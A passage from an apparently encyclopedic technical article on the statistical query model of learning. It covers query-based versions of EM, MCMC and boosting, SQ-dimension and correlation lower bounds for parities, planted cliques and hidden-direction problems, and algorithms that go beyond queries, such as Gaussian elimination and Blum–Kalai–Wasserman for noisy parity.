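Expectation-maximisation (EM) replaces the all-or-nothing assignment with a fractional one. For a mixture of normal distributions, the current parameters give each point x a probability rⱼ(x) of having come from component j. If the current guess is two equally likely components with variance 1 and centres −1 and 2, a point at x = 1 counts 82 per cent towards the centre at 2 and 18 per cent towards the one at −1. The learner queries E[rⱼ(x)], E[rⱼ(x)x] and the average of rⱼ(x) times each product of two coordinates of x. This takes 1,155 queries per step for 5 components in 20 dimensions. The learner then computes the new weights, centres and covariances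 by division and subtraction. EM needs moments only up to order 2, but it can settle on a poor solution from a bad starting point, even when the query answers are precise.

Decision trees can also be learned from counts alone. ID3 grows a tree by splitting each node on the attribute with the highest information gain, the one that most reduces uncertainty about the label. Blum and colleagues calculate this gain by querying how often an example reaches the node with each combination of attribute value and label. When too few examples reach a node for reliable counts, the learner stops splitting and labels the node by majority.

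### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo uses a random walk to draw samples from a complicated distribution. Feldman and colleagues describe its use in the search for planted cliques, where the learner looks for a unit vector u with a large r-th moment f(u) = E[(u·x)ʳ]. Gradient ascent on f can end at one of exponentially many local maxima. The random walk instead visits each u with frequency proportional to e^(f(u)).

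At each step the learner picks a random vector u′ near the current u and estimates f(u′) with one query, after scaling. It moves to u′ with probability e^(f(u′) − f(u)), or with certainty if f(u′) is larger than f(u). Choosing u′ and randomly deciding whether to move require no data. If f falls from 2 to 1.5, the learner should move with probability 0.61. With errors of up to 0.05 in both values of f, the computed probability can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.67.

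Simulated annealing multiplies f by a factor that grows during the walk, so the visits concentrate near the highest maxima. The factor also multiplies the errors, so the tolerance has to shrink as the walk goes on. In both methods each step takes little work, but the number of steps can be very large.

### Boosting

Boosting turns a slight advantage over guessing into a small error by training each new hypothesis on a distribution that gives more weight to the examples earlier hypotheses got wrong. A statistical query learner cannot resample its data, but Aslam and Decatur showed that it can simulate the new distribution by changing its queries.

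Robert Schapire's original scheme uses three hypotheses. The learner trains h₁ on D, and h₂ on a distribution in which half of the weight is on examples that h₁ gets wrong. For a query φ, the average over this second distribution is

½·E[φ·1(h₁ wrong)]/Pr[h₁ wrong] + ½·E[φ·1(h₁ right)]/Pr[h₁ right],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each term is a ratio of two ordinary queries on D. The learner trains h₃ only on inputs where h₁ and h₂ disagree, again by dividing one answer by another. The majority vote of the three needs no data. If each has error β on its own distribution, the vote has error at most 3β² − 2β³ on D, which turns 0.4 into 0.352. Applying the scheme to its own output five times brings the error below 3 per cent, with 3⁵ = 243 basic hypotheses.

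The divisions mean that the queries need more accurate answers. As the error falls, the hard examples become rarer, so the tolerance on D has to shrink roughly in proportion to ε.

Boosting also requires a weak learner that works on every distribution it might face. Reyzin gives a class of functions for which no efficient statistical query learner does this. The label is 1 if x₁ = 1, and otherwise an unknown parity of the input bits. Under the uniform distribution, always predicting 1 is right about three quarters of the time. A boosting algorithm would then concentrate on inputs with x₁ = 0, where the label is a parity and no efficient statistical query learner does better than random guessing.

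### Ten algorithms on many processors

Computer engineering provided an early test of how many standard methods fit the model. By the mid-2000s, manufacturers were adding processor cores instead of making each core much faster, so programs had to divide their work to benefit. Chu, Kim and colleagues observed in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (2006) that an algorithm that uses its data only through averages can split the examples among the cores, sum each share separately, and combine the partial sums. They called this the summation form. The result is the same as on one core, apart from rounding.

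They wrote ten common algorithms in this form:

- linear regression with weighted examples, logistic regression and support vector machines
- naive Bayes and Gaussian discriminant analysis, which classify inputs by modelling each class separately
- k-means and EM
- principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals
- backpropagation for a small neural network.

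Two processors made the algorithms 1.82 to 2.08 times as fast on average across ten data sets of 30,000 to 2.5 million examples. Some speed-ups exceeded 2 because the single-processor versions left the processor partly idle. On a simulated 64-core chip, the neural network ran 54 times as fast and logistic regression 53 times. Chu and colleagues named parity as an example that does not fit the statistical query model.

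The experiment tested whether the algorithms can be written as sums over examples, which is only part of what the statistical query model requires. The sums were exact, so the speed-ups don't show how well the algorithms would work with errors of size τ. The experiment wasn't meant to measure accuracy either, and some runs applied regression to categorical data, which made the output meaningless.

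The summation form can also waste computation. Stochastic gradient methods usually update the parameters after every example, which would force the cores to wait for one another, so Chu and colleagues used the gradient over the whole data set. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, this form can be inefficient by a factor of up to the number of examples. With a million examples, one pass over the data gives a million stochastic updates but only one full gradient step.

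### Matrix averages and planted directions

The statistical query versions of most of these techniques need somewhat more data than the ordinary versions, and in some matrix problems they need far more.

Suppose each example is an n × n matrix with operator norm at most 1, meaning that it never makes a vector longer. The learner wants to estimate the mean matrix to within ε = 0.1 in the same norm. Averaging O(log n) examples is enough. A standard inequality for sums of random matrices gives about 2,300 examples for n = 1,000 and about 3,700 for n = 1,000,000.

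Li, Nikolov and colleagues (2019), in *On Mean Estimation for General Norms with Statistical Queries*, proved that a learner with polynomially many queries needs a tolerance of order ε/√n. This corresponds to about n/ε² samples, which for ε = 0.1 is 100,000 when n = 1,000 and 100 million when n = 1,000,000. In their hard case, each matrix has a single 1 or −1 in every row and column, at random positions. The signs lean slightly towards a hidden pattern aᵢbⱼ, where a and b are vectors of signs. Unless its tolerance is of order ε/√n, a query can distinguish only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns from unbiased signs. The bound is tight, because treating the matrix as a vector of n² numbers and estimating it with Kashin's representation works with a tolerance of this order.

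The difference comes from how errors in the entries combine. Suppose every entry of the estimated mean is off by δ. If the signs of the errors are random, as they roughly are in a sample average, the error matrix has an operator norm of about 2√n·δ. If an adversary chooses the signs to follow a pattern aᵢbⱼ, the norm is nδ. For n = 1,000, these norms are about 63δ and 1,000δ, and a statistical query learner has to allow for the larger one.

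Dudeja and Hsu (2020), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA*, found the same effect when estimating a hidden unit vector v. Each example is the matrix vvᵀ plus independent standard normal noise in every entry. An efficient algorithm can estimate v from about n examples by computing the top eigenvector or singular vector of their average, but a statistical query learner with polynomially many queries needs about n².

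Power iteration shows where the extra factor comes from. Let n = 1,000 and average m = 10,000 examples. A random starting vector has a component of about 1/√n = 0.032 along v, and one step preserves it but adds noise. The noise vector has length √(n/m) = 0.32, ten times the signal, but its direction is random, so its component along v is only about 1/√m = 0.01. The signal therefore exceeds the noise along v, and further steps amplify it. An oracle with the same accuracy may return an error of length 0.32 that points directly against the signal and cancels it. Ruling this out requires √(n/m) < 1/√n, so m must exceed n², or a million examples.

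In convex problems, inexact gradients add no such factor. Here the learner starts near a saddle point, where the true gradient is almost zero and a small error can hide it. Detecting whether a direction v exists is easier, because the sum of the diagonal entries has mean 1 if it does and 0 if the matrices are pure noise. One query with an estimation complexity slightly above n is enough to tell the two cases apart. Dudeja and Hsu note that this gap between detecting and finding v does not appear outside the statistical query model.

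They also treat arrays with more than two indices, called tensors. The table gives the order of the number of samples, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Task | Known efficient algorithms | Statistical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of n × n matrices, fixed error in operator norm | log n | n |
| Planted direction, n × n matrix | n | n² |
| Planted direction, n × n × n array, same vector for all three indices | n^1.5 | n² |
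| Planted directions, n × n × n array, a different vector for each index | n^1.5 | n³ |

Dudeja and Hsu conclude that these lower bounds are not evidence that the problems are computationally hard. They still consider the bounds useful, because an algorithm that tolerates adversarial errors does not depend on the noise being normal and independent, and real noise is often neither.

The choice of oracle can also create a discrepancy. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) consider labels that copy one of n uniform ±1 input bits. About log n examples identify the bit. Their oracle answers a query with a whole vector of length at most 1, and its error may be any vector of length up to τ. The natural query is yx/√n, whose average has length 1/√n, so the oracle may answer with the zero vector unless τ is smaller than 1/√n. They prove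 that any learner with this oracle needs at least τ²n/2 queries to find the bit with probability noticeably above one half, and conclude that the framework predicts polynomial complexity for a task with logarithmic complexity. Ordinary STAT queries avoid this problem because the label's correlation is 1 with the right bit and 0 with the others. With these queries, n queries of tolerance 0.4 are enough, and for n = 1,000 one sample of about 130 examples is enough to answer them all.

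## Problems that no efficient statistical query learner can solve

If the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits, no efficient statistical query learner can find the subset. Kearns proved this in the paper that introduced the model, and later work extended the argument to many other problems.

### One answer for nearly all parities

Let the inputs be uniform strings of four bits, and let φ be 1 if x₂ is 0 and the label is 1, and 0 otherwise. The average of φ is 0 if the hidden subset is empty or {2}, and 1/4 for every other subset. An oracle that answers 1/4 is therefore exactly right for 14 of the 16 parities.

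The same holds for every query φ and every n. With labels written as 1 and −1, the identity behind correlational queries shows that the average of φ is the sum of a label-free part N, which is the same for every hidden subset S, and the correlation of the parity χ_S with g(x) = ½[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)]. The squares of these correlations over all 2ⁿ parities add up to E[g²], which is at most 1. So fewer than 1/τ² parities have a correlation above τ in absolute value, and N is an allowed answer for all the others. With n = 50 and τ = 0.01, N is allowed for all but at most 10,000 of the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ parities.

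The oracle can answer every query with the expected value that query would have if the labels were uniformly random bits. The learner then asks the same queries for nearly every target parity, so choosing them adaptively doesn't help. After q queries, it has ruled out fewer than q/τ² parities. No single hypothesis is accurate for all the remaining parities. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a hypothesis with error ε on one has error at least ½ − ε on every other.

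Kearns reached the same conclusion by showing that the average of a query with values 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² when the parity is random. For n = 50, the standard deviation is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, far below any tolerance that a realistic sample could provide.

### SQ dimension

The argument works because different parities are uncorrelated. In 1994 a group that included Avrim Blum and Kearns turned this into a general measure. The SQ dimension of a concept class under a distribution D is the largest number s for which the class contains s functions f₁, …, f_s, with values 1 and −1, such that

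|E[fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x)]| ≤ 1/s for every pair i ≠ j.

The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and it averages 0 under the uniform distribution. The SQ dimension of the parity functions is therefore 2ⁿ, the size of the whole class.

Reyzin presents Balázs Szörényi's short proof that a learner must ask many queries when the SQ dimension is large. Let h be a correlational query with values between −1 and 1.

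1. Let A be the set of those functions fᵢ whose correlation with h is at least τ, and let F be the sum of the functions in A. Adding up the correlations gives E[hF] ≥ |A|τ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[hF]² is at most E[h²]·E[F²], and E[h²] is at most 1. Multiplying out E[F²] gives |A| terms equal to 1 and fewer than |A|² terms of at most 1/s each, so E[F²] ≤ |A| + |A|²/s.
3. Together, |A|²τ² ≤ |A| + |A|²/s. If sτ² is above 1, this means that |A| ≤ s/(sτ² − 1).
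4. The same limit holds for functions whose correlation with h is −τ or less. An answer of 0 therefore rules out at most 2s/(sτ² − 1) functions, and ruling out all s of them takes at least (sτ² − 1)/2 queries.

The final hypothesis can also have a correlation of τ or more with at most s/(sτ² − 1) of the functions. A learner that asks far fewer queries therefore does hardly better than guessing on most of the targets. The proof also covers general queries when the learner knows D, with g in place of h and N in place of 0.

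For parities with n = 50 and τ = 0.01, the formula gives (2⁵⁰ × 0.0001 − 1)/2, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁰ queries. (The direct count for parities gives twice as many, because it treats positive and negative correlations together.) Greater precision helps only when τ falls to about 2^(−n/2), and estimating a single answer that precisely takes about 2ⁿ examples:

| n | Queries needed at τ = 0.01 | Examples per answer at τ = 2^(−n/2) |
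|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 1 million |
| 30 | 54,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A class with a small SQ dimension s is easy to learn weakly. A largest set of functions in the class whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/(s + 1) has at most s members, because otherwise the dimension would be higher. Every target is in this set or has a correlation above 1/(s + 1) with some member, because otherwise adding it would make the set larger. So a learner can use s queries with a tolerance of order 1/s to find a function that does slightly better than guessing.

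A low SQ dimension does not guarantee that a class can be learned efficiently to high accuracy. The class from the discussion of boosting, in which the label is 1 when x₁ = 1 and an unknown parity otherwise, has an SQ dimension of at most 2, since any two of its members have correlation ½. Yet no efficient statistical query learner gets its error much below a quarter. Reyzin describes a "strong" SQ dimension that accounts for this difficulty. It allows the functions to be correlated, as long as all pairs have nearly the same correlation, and it is exponential in n for this class.

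Both dimensions assume that the learner knows D. Feldman showed that a class can be easy for statistical query learners under every known distribution but hard when the distribution is unknown. His example is the class of lines in a plane over a finite field.

### A bound without assumptions

The bound for parities is unconditional, whereas most evidence that a computational problem is hard depends on an assumption, such as P ≠ NP or the security of a cipher. The proof counts the targets that fit the answers, so the bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time and for functions φ of any complexity. Feldman calls this situation "rather unique" in computational complexity, where other unconditional bounds apply to a single problem or a narrow set of techniques.

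Parities on n bits have VC dimension n, so a few hundred clean examples contain enough information to determine a parity on 50 bits. A class of VC dimension v has an SQ dimension between roughly v and 2^O(v) under its hardest distribution. The lower bound holds because the class can label some set of v inputs in every possible way. If those inputs are named by strings of log₂ v bits, the labelings include all v parities of the strings, and these are pairwise uncorrelated under the uniform distribution on the inputs. Alexander Sherstov proved the upper bound, which parities match up to the constant in the exponent.

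### Decision trees, DNF formulas and automata

A class that contains many parities has an SQ dimension at least as large as the number of parities. A decision tree can compute the parity of log₂ n bits by testing all of them on every path, which takes n − 1 nodes. With n = 1,024 input bits, the tree tests 10 bits and has 1,023 nodes. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose the 10 bits, and the resulting parities are all uncorrelated. At τ = 0.01, a learner for trees of this size needs at least 1.7 × 10¹⁹ queries.

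The same holds for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join several "and" terms by "or". The parity of three bits, for example, is

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃) or (not x₁ and x₂ and not x₃) or (not x₁ and not x₂ and x₃).

A DNF formula can compute the parity of a set of bits with one term for each pattern that has an odd number of ones, so 512 terms are enough for 10 bits. For decision trees and DNF formulas of size n, the SQ dimension is at least n^(c·log n) for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

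Finite automata are even harder to learn from statistical queries, because small automata can compute parities. An automaton reads the input one bit at a time and keeps track of a single state. To compute a parity, it needs two states per position, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", and it switches between them when it reads a 1 at a position in the hidden subset. Since 2n + 1 states are enough for any subset of n bits, automata of this size have an SQ dimension exponential in n. Reyzin and three co-authors proved in 2010 that randomly generated trees, formulas and automata are also hard for statistical query learners under some input distributions.

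For decision trees under the uniform distribution, the bound is close to the best possible. A tree with 1,024 leaves has at most 1,024 nodes at depth 14, and each receives one input in 16,384, so cutting the tree off there changes the label of at most 6.25 per cent of inputs. The truncated tree is a weighted sum of parities on at most 14 bits each, which the low-degree method of the previous section can learn with n^O(log n) queries.

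### Average correlation and planted cliques

Problems without labels have no target functions to correlate. Feldman and colleagues instead compare each possible data distribution D′ with a fixed reference distribution D₀, such as uniform bits. For every query φ,

E_D′[φ] − E_D₀[φ] = E_D₀[φ(x)·(D′(x)/D₀(x) − 1)],

so the function D′/D₀ − 1 takes the place of the target. Suppose, for instance, that D′ is uniform over the strings with an odd number of ones in a hidden subset. Then D′/D₀ is 2 on those strings and 0 on the rest, and subtracting 1 gives a parity with values 1 and −1.

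The pairwise correlation of two distributions is the absolute value of the average, under D₀, of the product of their functions. The average correlation of a set of distributions is the mean pairwise correlation over all pairs, including each distribution paired with itself. For a number γ, let d be the largest value such that every subset containing at least a fraction 1/d of the distributions has average correlation at most γ. Feldman and colleagues call d the statistical dimension and prove that telling the distributions from D₀ takes at least d queries to STAT(√γ) or VSTAT(1/(3γ)).

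The proof for STAT follows the same steps as Szörényi's. If one query can distinguish every distribution in a subset from D₀ with tolerance τ = √γ, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the subset's average correlation exceeds τ² = γ, so the subset contains less than a fraction 1/d of the distributions. If the oracle always answers as if the data came from D₀, each query therefore rules out less than a fraction 1/d of the distributions.

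Feldman and colleagues developed the method for the planted biclique problem, in which a fraction k/n of the random strings have 1s at all k positions of a hidden set. Under the uniform reference distribution, two hidden sets that share λ positions have correlation

(k/n)²·(2^λ − 1).

For n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, about 99 per cent of pairs of possible sets share no position and have correlation 0. The few pairs with a large overlap have enormous correlations, so a bound based on the largest correlation would be useless. These pairs are too rare to raise the average much, even within fairly small collections of these sets.

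By the theorem, if k ≤ n^(1/2 − δ) for a constant δ > 0, then for any r > 0 the problem takes at least n^Ω(log r) queries to VSTAT(n²/(rk²)). In the example, the more explicit form of the bound gives at least 33 million queries to VSTAT(1,040,000), and each halving of the estimation complexity multiplies the query bound by 100. Querying each position separately takes only a million queries, but it requires VSTAT(16n²/k²), which is VSTAT(1.6 billion) here.

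The parameters matter because n such strings form the adjacency matrix of a random bipartite graph with n vertices on each side and a planted clique with k vertices on each side. A learner given one graph can expect at best about VSTAT(n), and n²/k² exceeds n exactly when k is below √n. Spectral methods and several others find planted cliques of size about √n in polynomial time, but none of them works for much smaller cliques. According to Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, the problem is still widely conjectured to be hard when k is below about √n.

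Theorists still use average correlation. *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (2026) uses it to bound how much statistical query algorithms can improve on ordinary least squares when the noise level differs between examples.

### Hiding a distribution in one direction

Most recent bounds use a construction from *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016). The data follow a chosen one-dimensional distribution A along a hidden unit vector v in n dimensions, and independent standard normal distributions in all perpendicular directions. The learner has to find v, or at least detect that the data are not entirely normal.

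If the mean of A is not 0, the learner can find v with n queries, and if the variance is not 1, it can find v from the covariance matrix. In general, if A first differs from the normal distribution in its moment of order k + 1, the learner can find v by estimating all of the roughly nᵏ⁺¹ moments of that order. A hard problem therefore needs an A that shares many moments with the normal distribution but still differs substantially from it.

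For example, let A take the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Its first five moments are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, the same as those of a standard normal variable, but its sixth is 9 instead of 15. Shrinking the three points slightly and adding a little normal noise keeps the first five moments unchanged. The data then lie in three thin parallel slabs, which Diakonikolas and colleagues compare to pancakes. Anyone who knew v could see the slabs in a histogram of a few dozen examples projected onto v.

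A learner that projects the data onto most other directions u learns almost nothing about v. If the cosine of the angle between u and v is t, the projected data have the distribution of t·a + √(1 − t²)·z, where a comes from A and z is standard normal. The first five moments of this distribution match those of a standard normal, and the sixth differs by 6t⁶. In 10,000 dimensions a random direction typically has t ≈ 0.01, so the sixth moment differs by about 6 × 10⁻¹².

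Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that two hidden directions v and v′ give distributions with a correlation of order (v·v′)ᵏ⁺¹, where k is the number of shared moments. For any c between 0 and ½, n-dimensional space contains 2^Ω(n^c) nearly perpendicular unit vectors, with pairwise inner products of at most n^(c − 1/2). By the SQ dimension argument, the learner must either ask exponentially many queries or use queries with an estimation complexity of about n^((k+1)(1/2 − c)). For the three slabs, with k = 5 and c close to 0, this is nearly n³, or 10¹² samples in 10,000 dimensions.

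The proof requires that A not be too concentrated, meaning that its χ²-divergence from the normal distribution is finite, so the slabs need some thickness. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), a later proof works without this condition, using only the matching moments, but it gives weaker bounds when the exact power of n matters.

A mixture of j normal distributions can share 2j − 1 moments with a single normal distribution. Learning arbitrary mixtures of j normal distributions in n dimensions therefore takes exponentially many queries or a tolerance of n^(−Ω(j)). In the running times of known algorithms, the exponent of n also grows with j. In the hard cases, on the order of j·log n examples determine the mixture, and a statistical query learner needs only about that many if it has time to try exponentially many directions, so Diakonikolas and colleagues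 emphasise that their bounds limit running time, not sample size.

Outliers can also hide a direction v in which the good data have low variance. Suppose 99 per cent of the data have variance 0.4 along v, and the remaining 1 per cent sit around −7.7 and 7.7. The overall variance along v is about 1, and the first three moments match those of clean data with variance 1. Estimating the covariance of the good data to within a factor of 2 takes on the order of n examples, given unlimited computing time, but efficient statistical query algorithms need nearly n². Known efficient algorithms achieve this bound.

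The method can also show that corruption is harder to handle when an adversary can remove data as well as add it. If an adversary may both add and remove an ε fraction of normal data, efficient statistical query algorithms can estimate the mean only to within about ε√log(1/ε). Reaching an error of order ε takes at least n^Ω(log^¼(1/ε)) queries or a correspondingly small tolerance. If the adversary can only add points, an efficient algorithm can reach an error of order ε.

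### Two bounds from 2026

Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, apply the construction to halfspaces when the labels need not follow any halfspace. For normally distributed inputs, statistical query algorithms need about n^Ω(1/ε²) resources to get within ε of the best halfspace's error. Smoothed learning has an easier goal because the learner competes with the best halfspace's error after normal noise of size σ is added to the inputs, so it need not match a halfspace that relies on very fine distinctions.

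They prove that a learner still needs exponentially many queries or a tolerance of

n^(−Ω(log(1/ε) + 1/(σ + ε)²)).

The best known algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and has complexity n^(Õ(1/σ²)·log(1/ε)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, smoothing reduces the lower bound on the exponent from 10,000 to under 100.

The proof shows why fitting polynomials is nearly the best method. The learner's data have a hidden direction v, and the label depends only on v·x. For each label, v·x has the same first k moments as a normal distribution, so low-order moments show no connection between inputs and labels. By linear programming duality, a smoothed halfspace can noticeably predict such labels if and only if no polynomial of degree k approximates it to within about ε on average. The degree needed for that approximation also determines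 the running time of the polynomial algorithm. Diakonikolas and Kane add that the algorithm handles every other target under normal inputs in similar time, n^O(log(1/ε)/σ²), so more complicated classes cannot give much stronger lower bounds here.

In *Beyond Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2026) study targets that output 1 when j quadratic inequalities all hold. For example, two such inequalities describe a spherical shell. Their algorithm learns these targets under normal inputs in time n^O(j)·2^O(log³(1/ε)), where the constant in the second exponent depends on j, compared with n^O(j²/ε²) for the earlier method. They also prove that a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries or a tolerance of n^(−Ω(j)) to do even slightly better than guessing, so the exponent of n has to grow with j.

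A statistical query learner can learn an intersection of j halfspaces with complexity bounded by a fixed power of n. The hard case for quadratic inequalities involves a single hidden direction, and its geometry may explain why the two classes differ. Each quadratic inequality can remove one interval from a line, so j of them can leave j + 1 separate pieces, like the slabs in a mixture. Halfspaces always leave a single interval, and the learner can find the direction from the first two moments.

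### Lower bounds and other algorithms

A statistical query lower bound covers every algorithm that succeeds with any answers within the tolerance. This includes gradient descent, moment methods, clustering and boosting, in any combination. The bound does not cover algorithms that rely on individual examples rather than approximate averages. Parities are the standard example, because no efficient statistical query algorithm learns them, but Gaussian elimination learns them efficiently from clean examples.

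So the bounds for decision trees and DNF formulas do not prove that these classes are hard to learn. Reyzin interprets them as explaining why nobody has found an efficient algorithm, and concludes that finding one would require fundamentally different methods. Feldman and colleagues likewise conclude that finding planted bicliques much smaller than √n would require an algorithm with no statistical counterpart.

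Lower bounds also depend on the input distribution. Parities are hard to learn under the uniform distribution, but if D is uniform over the n inputs that contain a single 1, each label shows whether one bit is in the hidden subset. A learner can then find the subset with n queries of tolerance 1/(3n).

Ordinary methods can also need fewer samples than the bounds imply, as when searching for planted directions in noisy matrices. The gap is just as wide for arrays with four indices. According to Maleki and colleagues, spectral methods need about n² samples for these arrays, while statistical query algorithms with polynomially many queries need n³ if the array is symmetric and n⁴ if it is not.

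Theorists therefore compare several kinds of evidence that a problem is hard. They can show that an efficient solution would also solve a problem that people already believe to be hard, such as planted clique, but this relies on an unproven conjecture. They can also show that every low-degree polynomial in the whole data set fails. Such polynomials can combine many examples in one term, which a statistical query cannot do. In some settings, a statistical query lower bound implies a low-degree lower bound, and vice versa. Maleki and colleagues list when and why the two disagree as an open problem.

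## Algorithms that go beyond statistical queries

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can learn parity functions because it adds one example to another, which an algorithm cannot do if it only has access to averages over the whole distribution.

### Gaussian elimination

Since the label of x is its dot product with the hidden vector s, modulo 2, each example is a linear equation in the unknown bits of s. For the hidden vector 1011, the inputs 1011, 1111, 1110 and 0010 have the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1, which gives four equations:

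1. s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1
2. s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1
3. s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0
4. s₃ = 1

Modulo 2, anything added to itself is 0, so adding two equations cancels every unknown they share. Adding equations 1 and 2 gives s₂ = 0, and adding equations 2 and 3 gives s₄ = 1. With s₃ = 1, equation 1 then gives s₁ = 1, and the learner has the vector 1011.

Gaussian elimination learns parity functions on n bits from slightly more than n random examples, using about n³ bit operations. For n = 50 that is about 125,000 operations, compared with 5.6 × 10¹⁰ statistical queries at tolerance 0.01.

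Suppose noise flips the label of 1110, so that equation 3 becomes s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1. The same steps give s₂ = 0, s₄ = 0, s₃ = 1 and s₁ = 0. The answer 0010 fits all four examples but is wrong on half of all inputs.

A learner can keep drawing fresh examples until it gets a noise-free set, testing each candidate on further data. With 100 bits and η = 0.1, a set of 100 examples is noise-free about once in 38,000 attempts. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, that happens about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Retrying takes polynomial time only if the noise rate falls as n grows. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that it does so at noise rates of order (log n)/n, but that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for noise of order (log n)²/n. For n = 1,000, with natural logarithms, these rates are 0.7 and 4.8 per cent, and the expected number of attempts is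 about 1,000 at the first rate and about 10²¹ at the second.

### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

Gaussian elimination fails on noisy labels because it computes each bit of the solution as a sum of many labels. With 64 unknown bits, a typical sum contains about 32 labels. If each label is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the sum is right only 50.04 per cent of the time. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method that adds far fewer examples but must draw many more.

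Their algorithm divides the n positions into a blocks of b bits and clears one block at a time. In the four-bit example, let the last two bits be a block. The inputs 1011 and 1111 agree on it, so their sum, 0100, has zeros there. Adding their labels gives 0, which is the second hidden bit. In general, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the examples into buckets according to their last block. There are at most 2ᵇ buckets.
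2. In each bucket, pick one example, add it to all the others, and discard it. The rest now have zeros in the last block.
3. Repeat with the next block until only the first one is left. Each remaining example is now the sum of at most 2^(a−1) original ones.
4. Look for an example whose input has a single 1, at position i. Its label is a guess at the hidden bit sᵢ.
5. Repeat with new data and take a majority vote of the guesses. To find the bits in another block, clear the blocks in a different order.

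With 64 unknown bits in four blocks of 16 and a noise rate of η = 0.1, a batch of 262,144 examples loses at most 65,536 in each of three rounds, leaving at least 65,536. The first blocks of the remaining examples are uniformly random, so about 63 per cent of batches produce a guess for any given bit. Each guess is the sum of at most eight labels and is right at least 58 per cent of the time. About 500 guesses per bit, which take about 210 million examples, make all 64 majority votes correct with probability 95 per cent. At tolerance 0.01, a statistical query learner would need more than 9 × 10¹⁴ queries for the same task.

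For parities on all n bits, the best choice is about ½·log₂ n blocks of 2n/log₂ n bits. Each guess then sums about √n labels, and the number of votes, 2^O(√n), is small compared with the number of buckets. The total time and the number of examples are 2^O(n/log n), which is less than 2ⁿ but far from polynomial.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the hidden subset lies within the first log₂ n · log₂ log₂ n bits. For n = 65,536, these are the first 64 bits, and each block has log₂ n = 16 bits, so there are only n buckets. The class still contains more than polynomially many parities, so no efficient statistical query learner exists for it. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman used this class to separate the statistical query model from learning with random classification noise.

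The separation holds for any constant noise rate, but the number of votes rises steeply with η. It is about (1 − 2η)^(−log₂ n), which is n for η = 0.25, n^3.3 for η = 0.45 and n^6.6 for η = 0.495. Efficient learning in the stricter sense requires a running time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), but here the exponent of n grows without bound as η approaches 1/2. Jackson (2001) pointed out in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* that this left Kearns's question open in the strict sense.

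### The cost of going through queries

Jackson showed that statistical queries can be wasteful even when they lead to an efficient noise-tolerant learner. He considered algorithms that answer each query separately by averaging over a sample. These algorithms receive clean labels and may reuse examples across queries, but not arithmetic.

Every statistical query algorithm for learning parities on k bits takes time of order at least 2ᵏ. At tolerance τ it needs about 2ᵏτ² queries, and if each query takes about 1/τ² examples, the total is about 2ᵏ examples whatever the tolerance. Some queries might need fewer examples, so the full proof uses an amortised analysis, which averages the work over all the queries.

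If k is a constant multiple of log n, then 2ᵏ is polynomial in n and both kinds of learner are efficient. But with a fixed number a of blocks, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm has only 2^(k/a) buckets, and its running time is polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). For k = 40, a = 4 and η = 0.1, it needs about 3 million examples, while a learner derived from queries needs at least about 10¹² steps. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform can compute all the parity correlations at once, but it still takes 40 × 2⁴⁰ additions.

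Jackson obtained a similar gap with a different method. It is based on the Goldreich–Levin algorithm for finding large parity correlations and appears to withstand a much wider range of noise.

### Noisy parity in 2026

The general problem was still open in September 2026. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes two algorithms as still the state of the art after more than 20 years. One is by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. The other, by Vadim Lyubashevsky, needs only n^(1+γ) examples for any small constant γ > 0, because it makes new examples by adding random groups of old ones, but it runs more slowly, in time 2^O(n/log log n). Theorists commonly believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025).

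In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from that release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. They include a faster algorithm for the subset sum problem, but none is about noisy parity.

Researchers have made progress on variants of the problem. If the hidden subset has only k bits, the obvious method is to try every subset of that size. Chen (2025), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)*, reduces the time to about (ηn/k)ᵏ, ignoring constants. For n = 10,000, k = 4 and η = 0.01, this is about 400,000, whereas there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ subsets to try.

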